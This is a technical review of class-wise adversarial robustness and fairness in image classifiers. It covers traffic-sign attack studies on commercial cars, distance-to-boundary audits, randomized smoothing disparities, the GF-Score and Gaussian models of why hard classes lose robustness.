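Robust fairness means similar robustness in every class, while safety depends on the critical class being robust enough. Benz and colleagues considered these aims in two separate scenarios. In the first, all classes are equally important, and training should shrink the differences between them without lowering the average much. In the second, one class is critical, and training should make it more robust without weakening the others much.

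For a critical class s, the second aim amounts to a ceiling on its error:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(s) \le r$$

A model can satisfy the fairness constraint of Xu and colleagues, which compares each class with the average, by getting worse on other classes. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, cats, whose robust error is 82.7%, would meet the constraint if the average error rose to 72.7%. That would happen if the model became much easier to fool on airplanes, cars and ships. Xu and colleagues also minimize overall error, which discourages this solution.

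Lowering the robustness of the strong classes in this way protects nobody, since every cat image that was vulnerable before still is. The attacker no longer gains anything by choosing a class, but only because every class is now as easy to attack as the easiest one used to be.

Equalizing robustness across classes can reduce safety if the safety-critical class is already robust. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained models are robust on vehicles but not on most animals. A method that raises robustness on cats by lowering it on cars would improve worst-class robustness, but it would be a bad choice for a system that has to recognize cars.

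A minimum level of robustness is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a class fails less than 5% of the time under a given attack, a tester needs 59 independent test images with no failures, and a stronger attack might still succeed on those images. *GF-Score* offers a way to audit the classes in a finished model without retraining it or running attacks, though the audit requires access to the model's outputs.

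### Robustness of individual traffic signs

Nobody appears to have shown that stop signs are a weak class in adversarially trained models. A simple experiment could test this by adversarially training a sign classifier, attacking it strongly and reporting robust accuracy for each sign. Such results are hard to find, and the closest studies each omit part of this experiment.

Khan, Chowdhury and Khan (2022), in *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers*, published a full class-by-class table, but for a different kind of defence. Their system randomly crops and resizes each image, takes a vote among its components and uses text recognition to read words and numbers on the sign. They tested it on 18 classes from LISA, a dataset of American traffic signs. Under PGD with a radius of 0.1, an undefended network classified 8% of the images correctly and the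 defended system 87%.

The table gives their results for eight of the signs. Recall is the share of a sign's images that the system recognizes, which is the same as class accuracy. Precision is the share of images labeled as a sign that actually show that sign.

| Sign | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 35 | 99 | 98 | 92 |
| Stop | 97 | 91 | 79 |
| Yield | 95 | 94 | 81 |
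| Pedestrian crossing | 84 | 49 | 88 |
| Speed limit 65 | 73 | 99 | 134 |
| Lane ends | 73 | 100 | 62 |
| Stop ahead | 71 | 86 | 45 |
| Roundabout | 64 | 100 | 61 |

Stop signs have the fourth-highest recall of the 18 classes. The 33-point gap between them and roundabout signs is far too large to be sampling error, so recall differs markedly between classes here even without adversarial training. Khan and colleagues note that signs with text generally did better because the text reader can help with them. Stop signs may therefore do well because of the word printed on them, and an adversarially trained network without a text reader might not have that advantage.

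The attack may also have been weak. Doubling the radius to 0.2 hardly lowered the system's accuracy, although perturbations that large should give an attacker far more freedom. This is likely because the attack targeted the underlying network and ignored the cropping, the voting and the text reader. An attack designed for the whole system could lower the average accuracy and change how the signs rank.

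The system labelled about 150 images as pedestrian crossings, but roughly half of them were other signs, including speed limits. Such false alarms could make a car slow down for no reason. They lower the precision for this class but don't affect its accuracy (recall), which is 84%.

Two older studies did apply adversarial training to stop signs. *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2018) treats the stop sign as the most important class in GTSRB. Its classifier was trained with PGD-based adversarial training, possibly combined with the paper's extra weight on stop signs. It recognized 80.7% of stop signs attacked with a repeated version of the one-step attack. This is high by CIFAR-10 standards, but without the figures for other signs, we cannot tell whether stop signs are weak or strong relative to them.

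*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) obtained much worse results with simulated stickers on 40 stop signs from LISA. Most versions of adversarial training did barely better than no defence, and the best stayed below 50% accuracy against the stronger attacks. Randomized smoothing reached slightly above 60%, but its lead is uncertain because the sampling error near 50% is about 8 points with only 40 signs. The poor results of adversarial training are not very surprising, since PGD training prepares a network for small changes to all pixels, whereas a sticker makes large changes to a few. Robustness to small changes on stop signs is therefore weak evidence of robustness to stickers.

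The distinctive appearance of stop signs gives some reason to expect them to be relatively robust. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) compared attacks that turn one speed limit into another with attacks that turn a stop sign into a speed limit. Turning a stop sign into a speed limit was hardest, probably because the two signs look so different. This is consistent with results on CIFAR-10, where networks mostly confuse similar classes. But the comparison covers only one kind of error, and an attacker who just wants the car to miss the stop sign can use any other label.

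One recent defence against stickers covers parts of the image with masks and certifies an answer only if it stays correct under every pair of masks. According to *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), certification is difficult for traffic signs because a mask can hide the small central symbol that determines the class, such as the digits of a speed limit. A stop sign also has a distinctive outline, which should help. The paper's training method raised certified accuracy on GTSRB from 1.7–4.8% to 53.5–60.0%, depending on the network. These figures are again averages, and a breakdown by sign would show whether the outline helps.

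Robustness for pedestrians is harder to judge from benchmark results, because a driving system must detect a person before classifying one, and an attack can make it miss the person entirely. Tests on CIFAR-10 don't measure this error, since the network always assigns one of ten labels. In medical imaging, the critical class may be a malignant growth that closely resembles a benign one. Such a class could plausibly be a weak point because similar classes are easily confused, but results for cats and cars cannot confirm this.

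### Printed signs and commercial cars

In the best-known physical test, published in 2018, Eykholt and colleagues altered real stop signs. Fleet Management Weekly's *Researchers show simple stickers trick self driving cars* reports that a neural network consistently read one altered sign as a 45 mph speed limit, and that the errors persisted across different distances and angles. The researchers had trained the network themselves and did not test a commercial system.

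How well such results generalize depends heavily on the network. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) attacked a stop sign and a 30 speed-limit sign on several networks. The small networks that researchers in this field usually test were the easiest to fool. General-purpose networks were mostly much less vulnerable, and two compact ones resisted the attacks, but general-purpose networks were also less accurate on unaltered signs. The early stop-sign results may therefore be due as much to the one small network tested as to the stop sign itself.

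Xu and colleagues introduce the danger to driving by citing *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). That study used only speed-limit signs, not stop signs, because most commercial systems at the time could not recognize any others.

In the most informative commercial test so far, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*) drove four car models from 2023 and 2024 past stop signs and 25 mph signs carrying attack patterns meant to hide the sign from the car. They reproduced three published attacks and prepared each on two publicly available models, giving six attacks for every sign that a car could recognize. They ran each attack three times.

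| Car | Attacks that hid the stop sign | Attacks that hid the speed-limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | not recognized by this car |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | not recognized by this car | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | not recognized by this car | 0 of 6 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, while the car still read the speed limit correctly. This is the closest example of a weak stop-sign class in a commercial product, but the evidence is thin, because two successes falling at random among the 30 combinations would both land on stop signs about 15% of the time.

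Wang and colleagues also found a reason why an error by the recognition model may not become an error by the car. Three of the four cars remembered a sign once they had detected it. They kept it in memory for at least 60 seconds after it disappeared from view, until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, the chances are

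$$P(\text{hide}) = p^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attack has a 90% chance of working at each of 10 independent moments, it will hide a sign at all 10 about 35% of the time, but it will almost always fake a sign at least once. Real moments are not independent, but Wang and colleagues found the same effect with their own measures. The success rates of some attacks fell from a reported range of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less once the calculation included memory, even when the attacker knew the model's weights.

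However, memory cannot explain the whole pattern in the table. Car C1 had no such memory but resisted all six attacks on stop signs, whereas C2 had it and failed twice.

A later test of fake signs fits the predicted asymmetry. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that two production cars accepted fake 5 km/h speed limit and children-crossing signs in 97% of runs, with ten runs for each scenario. One of the cars does not recognize stop signs at all. For systems with memory, false detections of a class may therefore be a greater risk than missed ones, but the usual class-wise robust accuracy measures only the missed ones.

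Fooling a car's model with a fake stop sign does not always change how the car drives. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried printed patterns designed to make the model detect a stop sign. Several patterns often did, but the car did not stop.

Carmakers keep their recognition systems closed, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them used adversarial training. The commercial tests show that attacks can affect one sign but not another in the same car. They cannot show whether adversarial training caused this difference or would have reduced it.

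### Rare classes in real data

Unlike CIFAR-10, real-world image datasets are seldom balanced. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), a survey, describes unbalanced class frequencies as a basic feature of the task. Khan and colleagues' test set contains 171 images of the 55 mph sign and 33 of the merge sign. It has 79 images of stop signs, close to the class average of 81, so there is no particular reason to expect stop signs to be weak in that dataset because of rarity.

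For classes that are rare, an average over all images hides weakness more effectively. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, derive by how much. Let P_i be the share of class i in the data, C the number of classes and R_i the robust error of class i, with class 1 the most common. Let R be the average error over all images and R̄ the average when every class counts equally. Then

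$$\bar R - R = \sum_{i=2}^{C}\Big(\frac{1}{C}-P_i\Big)\,(R_i-R_1)$$

If one class has 95% of the images and a robust error of 20%, and another has 5% of the images and a robust error of 80%, the average robust error is 23% over all images but 50% over the two classes. Ordinary adversarial training minimizes the average over images, so improving the rare class does little to reduce the training loss. Zhang, Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker need not target classes in proportion to their frequency.

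The experiments use artificially unbalanced benchmarks. In the CIFAR-10 version, the most common class has 50 times as many training images as the rarest. A wide residual network trained with AWP classified 59.7% of unaltered images correctly on average over the ten classes, but only 50.2% over the eight rarer ones, which implies about 98% for the two most common. Under PGD, robust accuracy on the eight rarer classes was 14.9%. Similar networks average more than 50% under PGD when the training data are balanced, though the unbalanced set also contains fewer images overall.

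Class imbalance is a second source of weakness, in addition to the one seen on balanced benchmarks. A safety-critical class may suffer from either, both or neither.

Evidence from satellite images also suggests caution about transferring a list of weak classes from one application to another. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked six models that compare two images of the same place and report where the land cover changed, and from what to what. The models had been trained without attacks, and the PGD attack used a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 value. On a 100-point scale, the models' average scores for this combined task fell from 62–76 to 8–11. Their performance at detecting whether something had changed fell by only 23% to 32%.

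Yu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure: the model misses a real change, detects one that did not happen, or mislabels the land cover. They say these failures depend on both the class and the dataset. Their four datasets cover cities, cropland and dryland with different sets of labels, so a ranking of weak classes from one dataset could not be applied to all the others.

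## Distances to the decision boundary and certified bounds

Robust accuracy measures only whether attacks within one chosen radius succeed, so changing the radius can change which class looks weakest. Suppose every image of class A lies 9 units from the nearest misclassified point, while half the images of class B lie 4 units away and the other half 30. At a radius of 8, a perfect attack leaves class A with 100% robust accuracy and class B with 50%. At a radius of 10, class A drops to 0% and class B stays at 50%. Some studies therefore measure the distances, which can also be used to compare classes in naturally trained networks, where attacks at the usual radius succeed on every image.

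### Robustness bias

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, replaced the single radius with a curve. Let d(x) be the distance from input x to the nearest decision boundary, and let P be a group of inputs, such as a class or a demographic group. For each distance τ, the curve gives the share of the group that the model classifies correctly and that lies farther than τ from the boundary:

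$$I_P(\tau)=\frac{|\{(x,y)\in P:\ \hat y=y,\ d(x)>\tau\}|}{|P|}$$

At τ = 0 the curve gives the group's standard accuracy, and at τ = ε it gives the robust accuracy under a perfect attack of radius ε. The drop between the two is the boundary error. The area under the whole curve equals the group's mean distance, with misclassified inputs assigned a distance of zero.

By their definition, a classifier shows robustness bias if one group lies significantly closer to the decision boundary, or significantly farther from it, than the other inputs. An unbiased classifier would satisfy, for all groups P and P′ and every τ,

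$$\Pr(d(x)>\tau \mid x\in P,\ \hat y=y)\;\approx\;\Pr(d(x)>\tau \mid x\in P',\ \hat y=y)$$

Under this condition, an attacker would gain nothing by choosing one group over another. The condition covers only correctly classified inputs, but the index that Nanda and colleagues report in most experiments also includes misclassified ones. It compares the area under a group's curve with the area for the remaining inputs, so a group can score badly because the model misclassifies many of its members before any attack.

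### Bounds from above and below

Nobody can compute d(x) exactly for a deep network, but any successful attack gives an upper bound, because the nearest error is no farther away than the one the attack found. Nanda and colleagues used two attacks that search for the smallest change to the input, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that causes an error. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network by a linear model and steps towards that model's boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack treats the search as an optimization problem.

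For a lower bound they turned to randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the winning class receives a share p_A of the votes, then no change shorter than

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the answer, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1, a share of 90% certifies a radius of 0.64 and a share of 60% a radius of 0.13. At 50% or less, nothing follows. The share comes from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. It also covers less than the usual ℓ∞ attack may do, since changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74.

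The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, whose decision boundary may differ from the original network's. It is therefore not strictly a lower bound on d(x) for the original network, and Nanda and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the two kinds of estimate.

They checked the estimates against logistic regression, a linear model whose distances can be calculated exactly. Across 151 groups from five datasets, each attack matched the exact calculation on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 cases (83%). Smoothing matched it in 101 cases (67%), compared with about half for guessing. In five deep networks, the two attacks agreed in 94% of cases, but both overestimate the distance and could err in the same direction.

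### Classes and faces in undefended networks

Nanda and colleagues audited only naturally trained networks. On CIFAR-10, each class's bias had largely the same direction in all five networks. Classes therefore differ in their distance from the boundary even without adversarial training, which supports Benz and colleagues over Xu and colleagues on this point.

UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled with age, sex and race, was the most informative dataset for demographic groups. The networks sorted each face into one of five age groups. Nanda and colleagues call this task ethically flawed and used it only to illustrate the measurement. Faces labelled Black lay closer to the boundary than the rest in every network, and faces labelled Asian lay farther away. In a second face dataset, Adience, distances hardly differed between the sexes.

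Differences in accuracy and age may explain some of the racial difference. The networks classified only 66% to 71% of the faces correctly, so unequal accuracy across races may account for part of it. The racial groups may also differ in age. Each group's curve is an average of its age groups' curves, weighted by the number of photographs in each, and the networks were most robust on children under 15 and weak on people aged 40 to 60. If the photographs labelled Asian included a larger share of children, that group would look more robust even if race made no difference at any given age. Nanda and colleagues report age and race separately, so their results don't rule this out.

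Some of the bias came from earlier training. Five of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and they already showed bias after one epoch on UTKFace. A network trained from scratch showed almost none at that stage, because its predictions were still close to random. Two age groups, 15 to 25 and over 60, were more robust than average in some networks and less robust in others, so the images alone cannot determine which groups are more robust.

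### The same measure after adversarial training

Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2023), in *FARMUR*, extended the comparison to networks trained with TRADES. They calculated the area under each group's curve and the variance of those areas across groups. The groups were digits on MNIST, classes on CIFAR-10 and races on UTKFace. The last two columns of the table also show the standard deviation divided by the mean. Each pair of values lists the result for natural training first, then TRADES.

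| Network and dataset | Mean distance | Variance | Relative spread, natural | Relative spread, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.79, 1.26 | 0.014, 0.019 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 1.47, 1.96 | 0.048, 0.070 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.18, 0.48 | 0.003, 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Small network, UTKFace | 0.33, 1.34 | 0.007, 0.073 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The variance rose in every row, by a factor of 6.7 on CIFAR-10 and 10.4 on UTKFace, and Mousavi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes robustness less fair. But multiplying every distance by the same factor k multiplies the variance by k². The mean distance on CIFAR-10 grew 2.7-fold, which alone would raise the variance about sevenfold, and uniform growth on UTKFace would have raised it more than sixteenfold. Relative to the mean, the groups ended up about as unequal as before or slightly less so.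 The class errors on unaltered CIFAR-10 images similarly kept their ratios.

The absolute difference still matters because the attacker's radius is fixed and the weak groups gained less distance than the strong ones. It is also unclear how typical these networks are, since the TRADES network classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, almost the same as its naturally trained counterpart, whereas TRADES usually lowers standard accuracy by several points. Its robustness penalty may have been weak. The distances are also estimates. Each averages the last two steps of a DeepFool-style search, one before the label changes and one after, so it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on d(x).

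Evidence from outside image classification is mixed. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained models to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their logistic regression model predicted a high income more often for men than for women, by 19.0 percentage points after natural training and 18.5 after PGD training. An attack widened this gap, but PGD training prevented most of the widening. The gap between men and women in the share of actual high earners the model recognized, which is closer to class-wise accuracy, rose from 12.2 to 17.3 points on unaltered data with PGD training, but that increase is about the size of the standard deviation across the three training runs. Adversarial training can therefore leave one demographic gap nearly unchanged while possibly enlarging another, and results for image classes do not predict which.

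### What smoothing costs the weak classes

Xu and colleagues found the usual ranking of classes under randomized smoothing, another defence. Errors were high for cats and dogs and low for cars and ships.

In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) found that the disparity depends strongly on the amount of noise. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images, then smoothed each network with the noise level used in its training. The accuracies below are for unattacked images.

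| Noise σ | Weakest class (%) | Strongest class (%) | Gap (points) | Mean radius, correct images | Mean radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 25.6 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4 | 89.2 | 33.8 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 39.5 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 5.4 | 53.2 | 47.8 | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3.00 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 1.80 | 0.32 |

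The average certified radius of correctly classified images rises with each increase in noise, but fewer images are classified correctly. The last column counts misclassified images as zero, so dividing it by the column before it gives the overall accuracy, which falls from about 82% to 18%. The gap between classes doubles by σ = 1.00 and then narrows, only because the weakest class's accuracy is already near zero.

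The explanation that Mohapatra and colleagues offer is geometric. Noise with standard deviation σ on d pixel values has a typical length of σ√d, or about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5. If a class occupies an enclosed region of the input space and the noise usually reaches beyond it, most noisy copies of even its most central image land in other classes' territory and vote for them. Smoothing thus shrinks enclosed regions and enlarges the ones around them. For a region inside a ball of radius R and a problem with c classes, they prove that the region vanishes entirely once

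$$\sigma > R\sqrt{c/d}$$

All images with pixel values from 0 to 1 fit into a ball of radius √d/2, and certification needs more than half the votes, which corresponds to c = 2. A class whose region lies inside that ball therefore has no certifiable image once σ exceeds about 0.71, regardless of the number of pixels. The theorem explains why some classes must lose certifiable images, but showing that cats occupy a more enclosed region than cars would require measuring the regions.

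Training on noisy images partly counteracts the shrinking. When Mohapatra and colleagues used σ = 0.25 to smooth a network trained on clean images, at least eight of the ten classes had 0% accuracy and the best had 72%. Averaging the training loss over 10 or 25 noisy copies of each image slightly reduced the gap, but using 50 copies widened it. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls the gap a serious fairness issue that researchers must resolve before the method is ready for full practical use.

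If smoothing moves the boundary towards some classes and away from others, the certified radii of a smoothed network partly reflect the smoothing, which makes them a less reliable measure of the original network's distances to the boundary. This may be one reason why smoothing agreed with the exact distances less often than the attacks did.

### A score for each class without attacks

*GF-Score* avoids both attacks and added noise by working from the model's confidence. It builds on the GREAT Score, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. For an image x of class y, write p_k for the value between 0 and 1 that the model assigns to class k. The score of the image is

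$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{p_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}p_j(x),\;0\Big\}$$

The GREAT Score averages a per-image score, g(x), over images from a generative model. A misclassified image scores 0, and the maximum is about 1.25. Proponents of the GREAT Score interpret g(x) as a certified lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to alter the prediction.

*GF-Score* averages the images of each class separately. With n_k of the N images in class k, the overall score Ω is the weighted average of the class scores:

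$$\Omega=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\Omega_k$$

The paper reports that this decomposition held without numerical error for all 22 models tested. Any average splits this way, so the check confirms that the code is correct but does not test whether the score measures robustness.

Three indices then summarize the class scores: the range, the lowest score and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The Gini coefficient is half the average difference between two classes' scores, divided by the mean score, and is 0 when all classes have the same score. The table shows four of the 17 CIFAR-10 models under their leaderboard labels.

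| Model | Average score | Range | Gini | Weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 0.526 | 0.319 | 0.105 | 0.335 |
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.142 | 0.218 |
| Engstrom2019 | 0.126 | 0.234 | 0.327 | 0.024 |
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.047 |

Wu2020 is the fairest of all 17 models by range, and Augustin2020 is the least fair. Yet the strongest class of Wu2020 scores 0.158, lower than the weakest class of Augustin2020. If these scores are reliable, Augustin2020 protects every class better than Wu2020 does. Another index, the average minus half the range, moves Augustin2020 from second place to fifth but still leaves it far ahead of Wu2020.

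### Does disparity grow with robustness?

*GF-Score* reports that models with higher average scores also have a wider range of scores across classes, and presents this as evidence of a tension between robustness and fairness. It gives no correlation coefficient, but readers can calculate one from its table of 17 CIFAR-10 models.

| Index | Correlation with average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
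| Range | 0.87 | 0.68 to 0.95 |
| Gini coefficient | −0.80 | −0.93 to −0.52 |
| Weakest class | 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.99 |

The range of class scores grows with the average score, but it would also grow if a better model multiplied every class score by the same factor. The Gini coefficient removes that effect, and by this measure the models with higher average scores are more equal across classes. Their weakest classes also score higher. The data therefore support a tension between average score and equality only when equality is measured by absolute differences in score, which can grow without any class's score falling.

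The intervals are too narrow because they treat the models as independent. The 17 models come from ten first authors, and four of the models share the same one. With 1,000 images per class, the paper's bound on sampling error is 0.069 for each class score and twice that, or 0.137, for the range. Three models, including Wu2020, have a range smaller than 0.137. The bound is conservative and the true errors are probably smaller, but small differences between the models with the most equal class scores mean little.

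The relationship is weaker when RobustBench's attack-based accuracy replaces the average score. The correlation between attack-based accuracy and the range is 0.55 (interval 0.09 to 0.81). Augustin2020, which has the widest range, ranks second by average score but 13th by attack-based accuracy.

The five ImageNet models provide little further evidence. Their ranges lie between 1.13 and 1.23, close to the maximum of 1.25, because among 1,000 classes with 50 images each, some will score near the top and others near zero. Here too, the Gini coefficient falls as the average score rises, from 0.454 in the lowest-scoring model to 0.299 in the highest. In two models, the weakest class scores 0.000, meaning that the model recognizes essentially none of its images with any margin.

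### How much the confidence score certifies

A confidence margin guarantees a minimum distance to an error only if the margin cannot shrink too fast as the image changes. The factor √(π/2) corresponds to a margin that falls by at most about 0.8 per unit of ℓ2 distance. Ordinary networks need not satisfy that condition and can be very confident about images close to the boundary.

The formula cannot be a valid bound at every temperature T, the same constant as in the modified PGD attack of Tian and colleagues. Changing T does not change which class scores highest, so the decision boundaries stay where they are. Yet for one ImageNet model, lowering T from 1 to 0.10 raised the average "certified" distance from 0.280 to 0.575. Letting T approach zero would push the score of every correctly classified image towards 1.25, however vulnerable the network. Nothing in the calibration selects a temperature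 at which the bound is valid.

The calibration instead chooses the temperature at which the models' scores best reproduce their ranking by standard accuracy. For CIFAR-10 this gave T = 2.70 and raised the rank correlation with accuracy under attack from 0.66 to 0.87. That makes the score more useful for ranking models, but the published class scores and disparity indices use T = 1. The average score of Augustin_WRN_ext is six times that of the lowest-scoring model at T = 1, but only 1.4 times after calibration. The correlations above might therefore be quite different at the calibrated temperature.

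The generative model is another possible source of error, and *GF-Score* acknowledges that the generated images must closely resemble the real data. If the generated cats are less recognizable than the generated cars, every classifier will be less confident about the cats, and the cat class will look weak because of a flaw in the test images.

The weakness of cats is the most consistent result in *GF-Score*. Even in the four CIFAR-10 models where dogs score lowest, cats score within 0.015 of them. *GF-Score* infers from this consistency across models that vulnerability is an intrinsic property of the data. The strongest class varies more than it did in the attack tests of Tian and colleagues, where cars were always the strongest.

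Agreement between the models suggests a shared cause, but they have more in common than CIFAR-10's photographs. They were all trained on the same ten labels, which include both cat and dog, went through some form of robust training, and were given images from the same kind of generator. Any of these could make the cat class less robust in every model.

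## Mathematical models of why hard classes lose

Many networks share this weakness, which suggests a common cause. Theorists have looked for that cause in artificial problems whose classes are simple enough to calculate the best ordinary classifier and the best robust classifier exactly. Comparing the two shows the effect of training against an attack when nothing else changes.

### Two Gaussian classes and one threshold

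To rule out lower average accuracy as the explanation, Xu and colleagues designed a problem in which the average hardly moves.

One model has two equally common classes, each a round cloud of normally distributed points with d coordinates. The hard class is centred at (η, …, η) and the easy class at (−η, …, −η). The hard class is the more spread out one, with a standard deviation of Kσ in every coordinate, where K is greater than 1, compared with σ for the easy class.

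The classifier is linear, which means that it multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Every coordinate is equally informative, so the best weights are all equal, and only the threshold t on the plain sum of the coordinates remains to be chosen. That sum averages dη for the hard class and −dη for the easy class. If the classifier answers "hard" whenever the sum exceeds t, its standard errors are

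$$R_{\text{std}}(\text{hard})=\Phi\Big(\frac{t-d\eta}{K\sigma\sqrt d}\Big),\qquad R_{\text{std}}(\text{easy})=\Phi\Big(\frac{-t-d\eta}{\sigma\sqrt d}\Big)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations.

Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε. The best attack subtracts ε from every coordinate of a hard point, lowering the sum by dε, and adds ε to every coordinate of an easy point, raising the sum by dε. For any threshold, the robust error therefore equals the standard error of the same threshold when the two centres are at ±(η − ε). This means that adversarial training on the original classes amounts to natural training on classes whose centres are closer together.

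The best threshold for natural training is the point between the centres where the sum is equally likely under both classes:

$$t(\eta)=-\frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d\eta+K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2}+\frac{2\ln K}{K^2-1}\,d\sigma^2}$$

When the classes are far apart, this threshold is close to −dη(K − 1)/(K + 1), the point that lies the same number of standard deviations from each class's centre. That point is on the easy class's side of the midpoint because the hard class has the larger standard deviation. Replacing η with η − ε gives the best threshold for adversarial training. The formula's value rises as η falls, so the threshold moves towards the hard class.

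The attack shifts both classes by the same distance, but that distance is more standard deviations for the compact, easy class than for the wide, hard one. Minimizing the average robust error therefore moves the decision boundary toward the hard class, which reduces errors on the easy class and increases them on the hard class.

Xu and colleagues show that the best natural classifier already has a higher standard error on the hard class than on the easy one (Theorem 1). They then derive the class errors of the best robust classifier (Theorem 2) and show that adversarial training raises the standard error of the hard class and lowers that of the easy one (Corollary 1). Theorem 1 also applies when the class centres are moved, so the hard class always has the higher robust error at the radius used in training.

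### The effect in numbers

To illustrate the theorems, Xu and colleagues sampled two-dimensional points from two classes centred at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), with a variance of 2 for the hard class and 1 for the easy class. They fitted one ordinary and one adversarially trained logistic regression, with ε = 0.5, and plotted the two boundaries. The table's values are calculated from the exact best thresholds for these distributions, which may differ slightly from the fitted boundaries.

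| | Natural training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the sum | −0.56 | −0.35 |
| Standard error, hard class (%) | 1.12 | 1.48 |
| Standard error, easy class (%) | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Standard error, average (%) | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Robust error, hard class (%) | 3.74 | 4.68 |
| Robust error, easy class (%) | 4.25 | 3.06 |
| Robust error, average (%) | 3.99 | 3.87 |

The average standard error rises by only 0.05 points, while the gap between the classes grows from 0.37 to 0.98 points. So a larger disparity does not require lower average accuracy, at least in this problem.

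With the natural threshold, the easy class has the higher robust error because the attack shifts it by more standard deviations. Adversarial training reverses the order, leaving the hard class's robust error 1.6 points higher.

The overshoot lowers the average robust error very little. A threshold of −0.51 would give both classes a robust error of 3.94%, which is 0.07 points above the lowest possible average. At a radius of 1.5, the best robust threshold produces errors of 36.0% and 18.2%, and equalizing them at 27.9% would raise the average by 0.8 points. In this model, the disparity results from minimizing the average error, and a designer could remove it with only a small increase in that average by minimizing something else. Experiments are needed to determine whether the same is true of real networks.

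The boundary shift in the illustration does not appear to depend heavily on the restriction to linear classifiers. The best unrestricted classifier would enclose the compact class in a circle, and Xu and colleagues saw a similar shift when they trained a small nonlinear network on the same points.

### Where the model and the data part

Corollary 1 predicts that adversarial training lowers the easy class's standard error (its error on unaltered inputs). On CIFAR-10, however, standard error rose in every class, even cars, where it went from 1.8% to 6.1%. The average standard error nearly tripled, whereas in the two-dimensional example it barely changes.

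The robust errors in the example also differ from those on CIFAR-10. In the example, adversarial training makes the hard class easier to attack and improves average robustness by about a tenth of a point, whereas on CIFAR-10 it made every class harder to attack. Moving a single threshold can only transfer errors from one class to the other, while a network can also change which image features it uses.

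Xu and colleagues acknowledge the first mismatch in an appendix and extend the model to remove it. They add many weak coordinates whose centres are at ±γ, with γ smaller than ε. Such a coordinate carries some information about the class, but an attacker can shift it by more than γ and make it point to the wrong class. The best robust classifier gives it no weight, while the natural classifier uses it. Adversarial training therefore discards information that helped with both classes, so standard error rises for both. They prove in Theorem 3 that it rises more for the hard class.

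The published proof of Theorem 3 compares the values inside Φ rather than the resulting probabilities, which is not quite enough to prove the theorem. The conclusion still follows when both errors rise and stay below 50%, because Φ gets steeper over that range.

To measure the effect of the extension, we add 50 weak coordinates with centres at ±0.4 to the previous two, keeping the variances and the radius the same. The table lists the change in error, in percentage points, when adversarial training replaces natural training. For CIFAR-10, the hard class is cat and the easy class is car.

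| Change in error | Two coordinates | With 50 weak coordinates | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, hard class | +0.35 | +1.42 | +23.5 |
| Standard, easy class | −0.26 | +0.46 | +4.3 |
| Robust, hard class | +0.95 | −7.8 | −17.3 |
| Robust, easy class | −1.19 | −32.3 | −65.7 |

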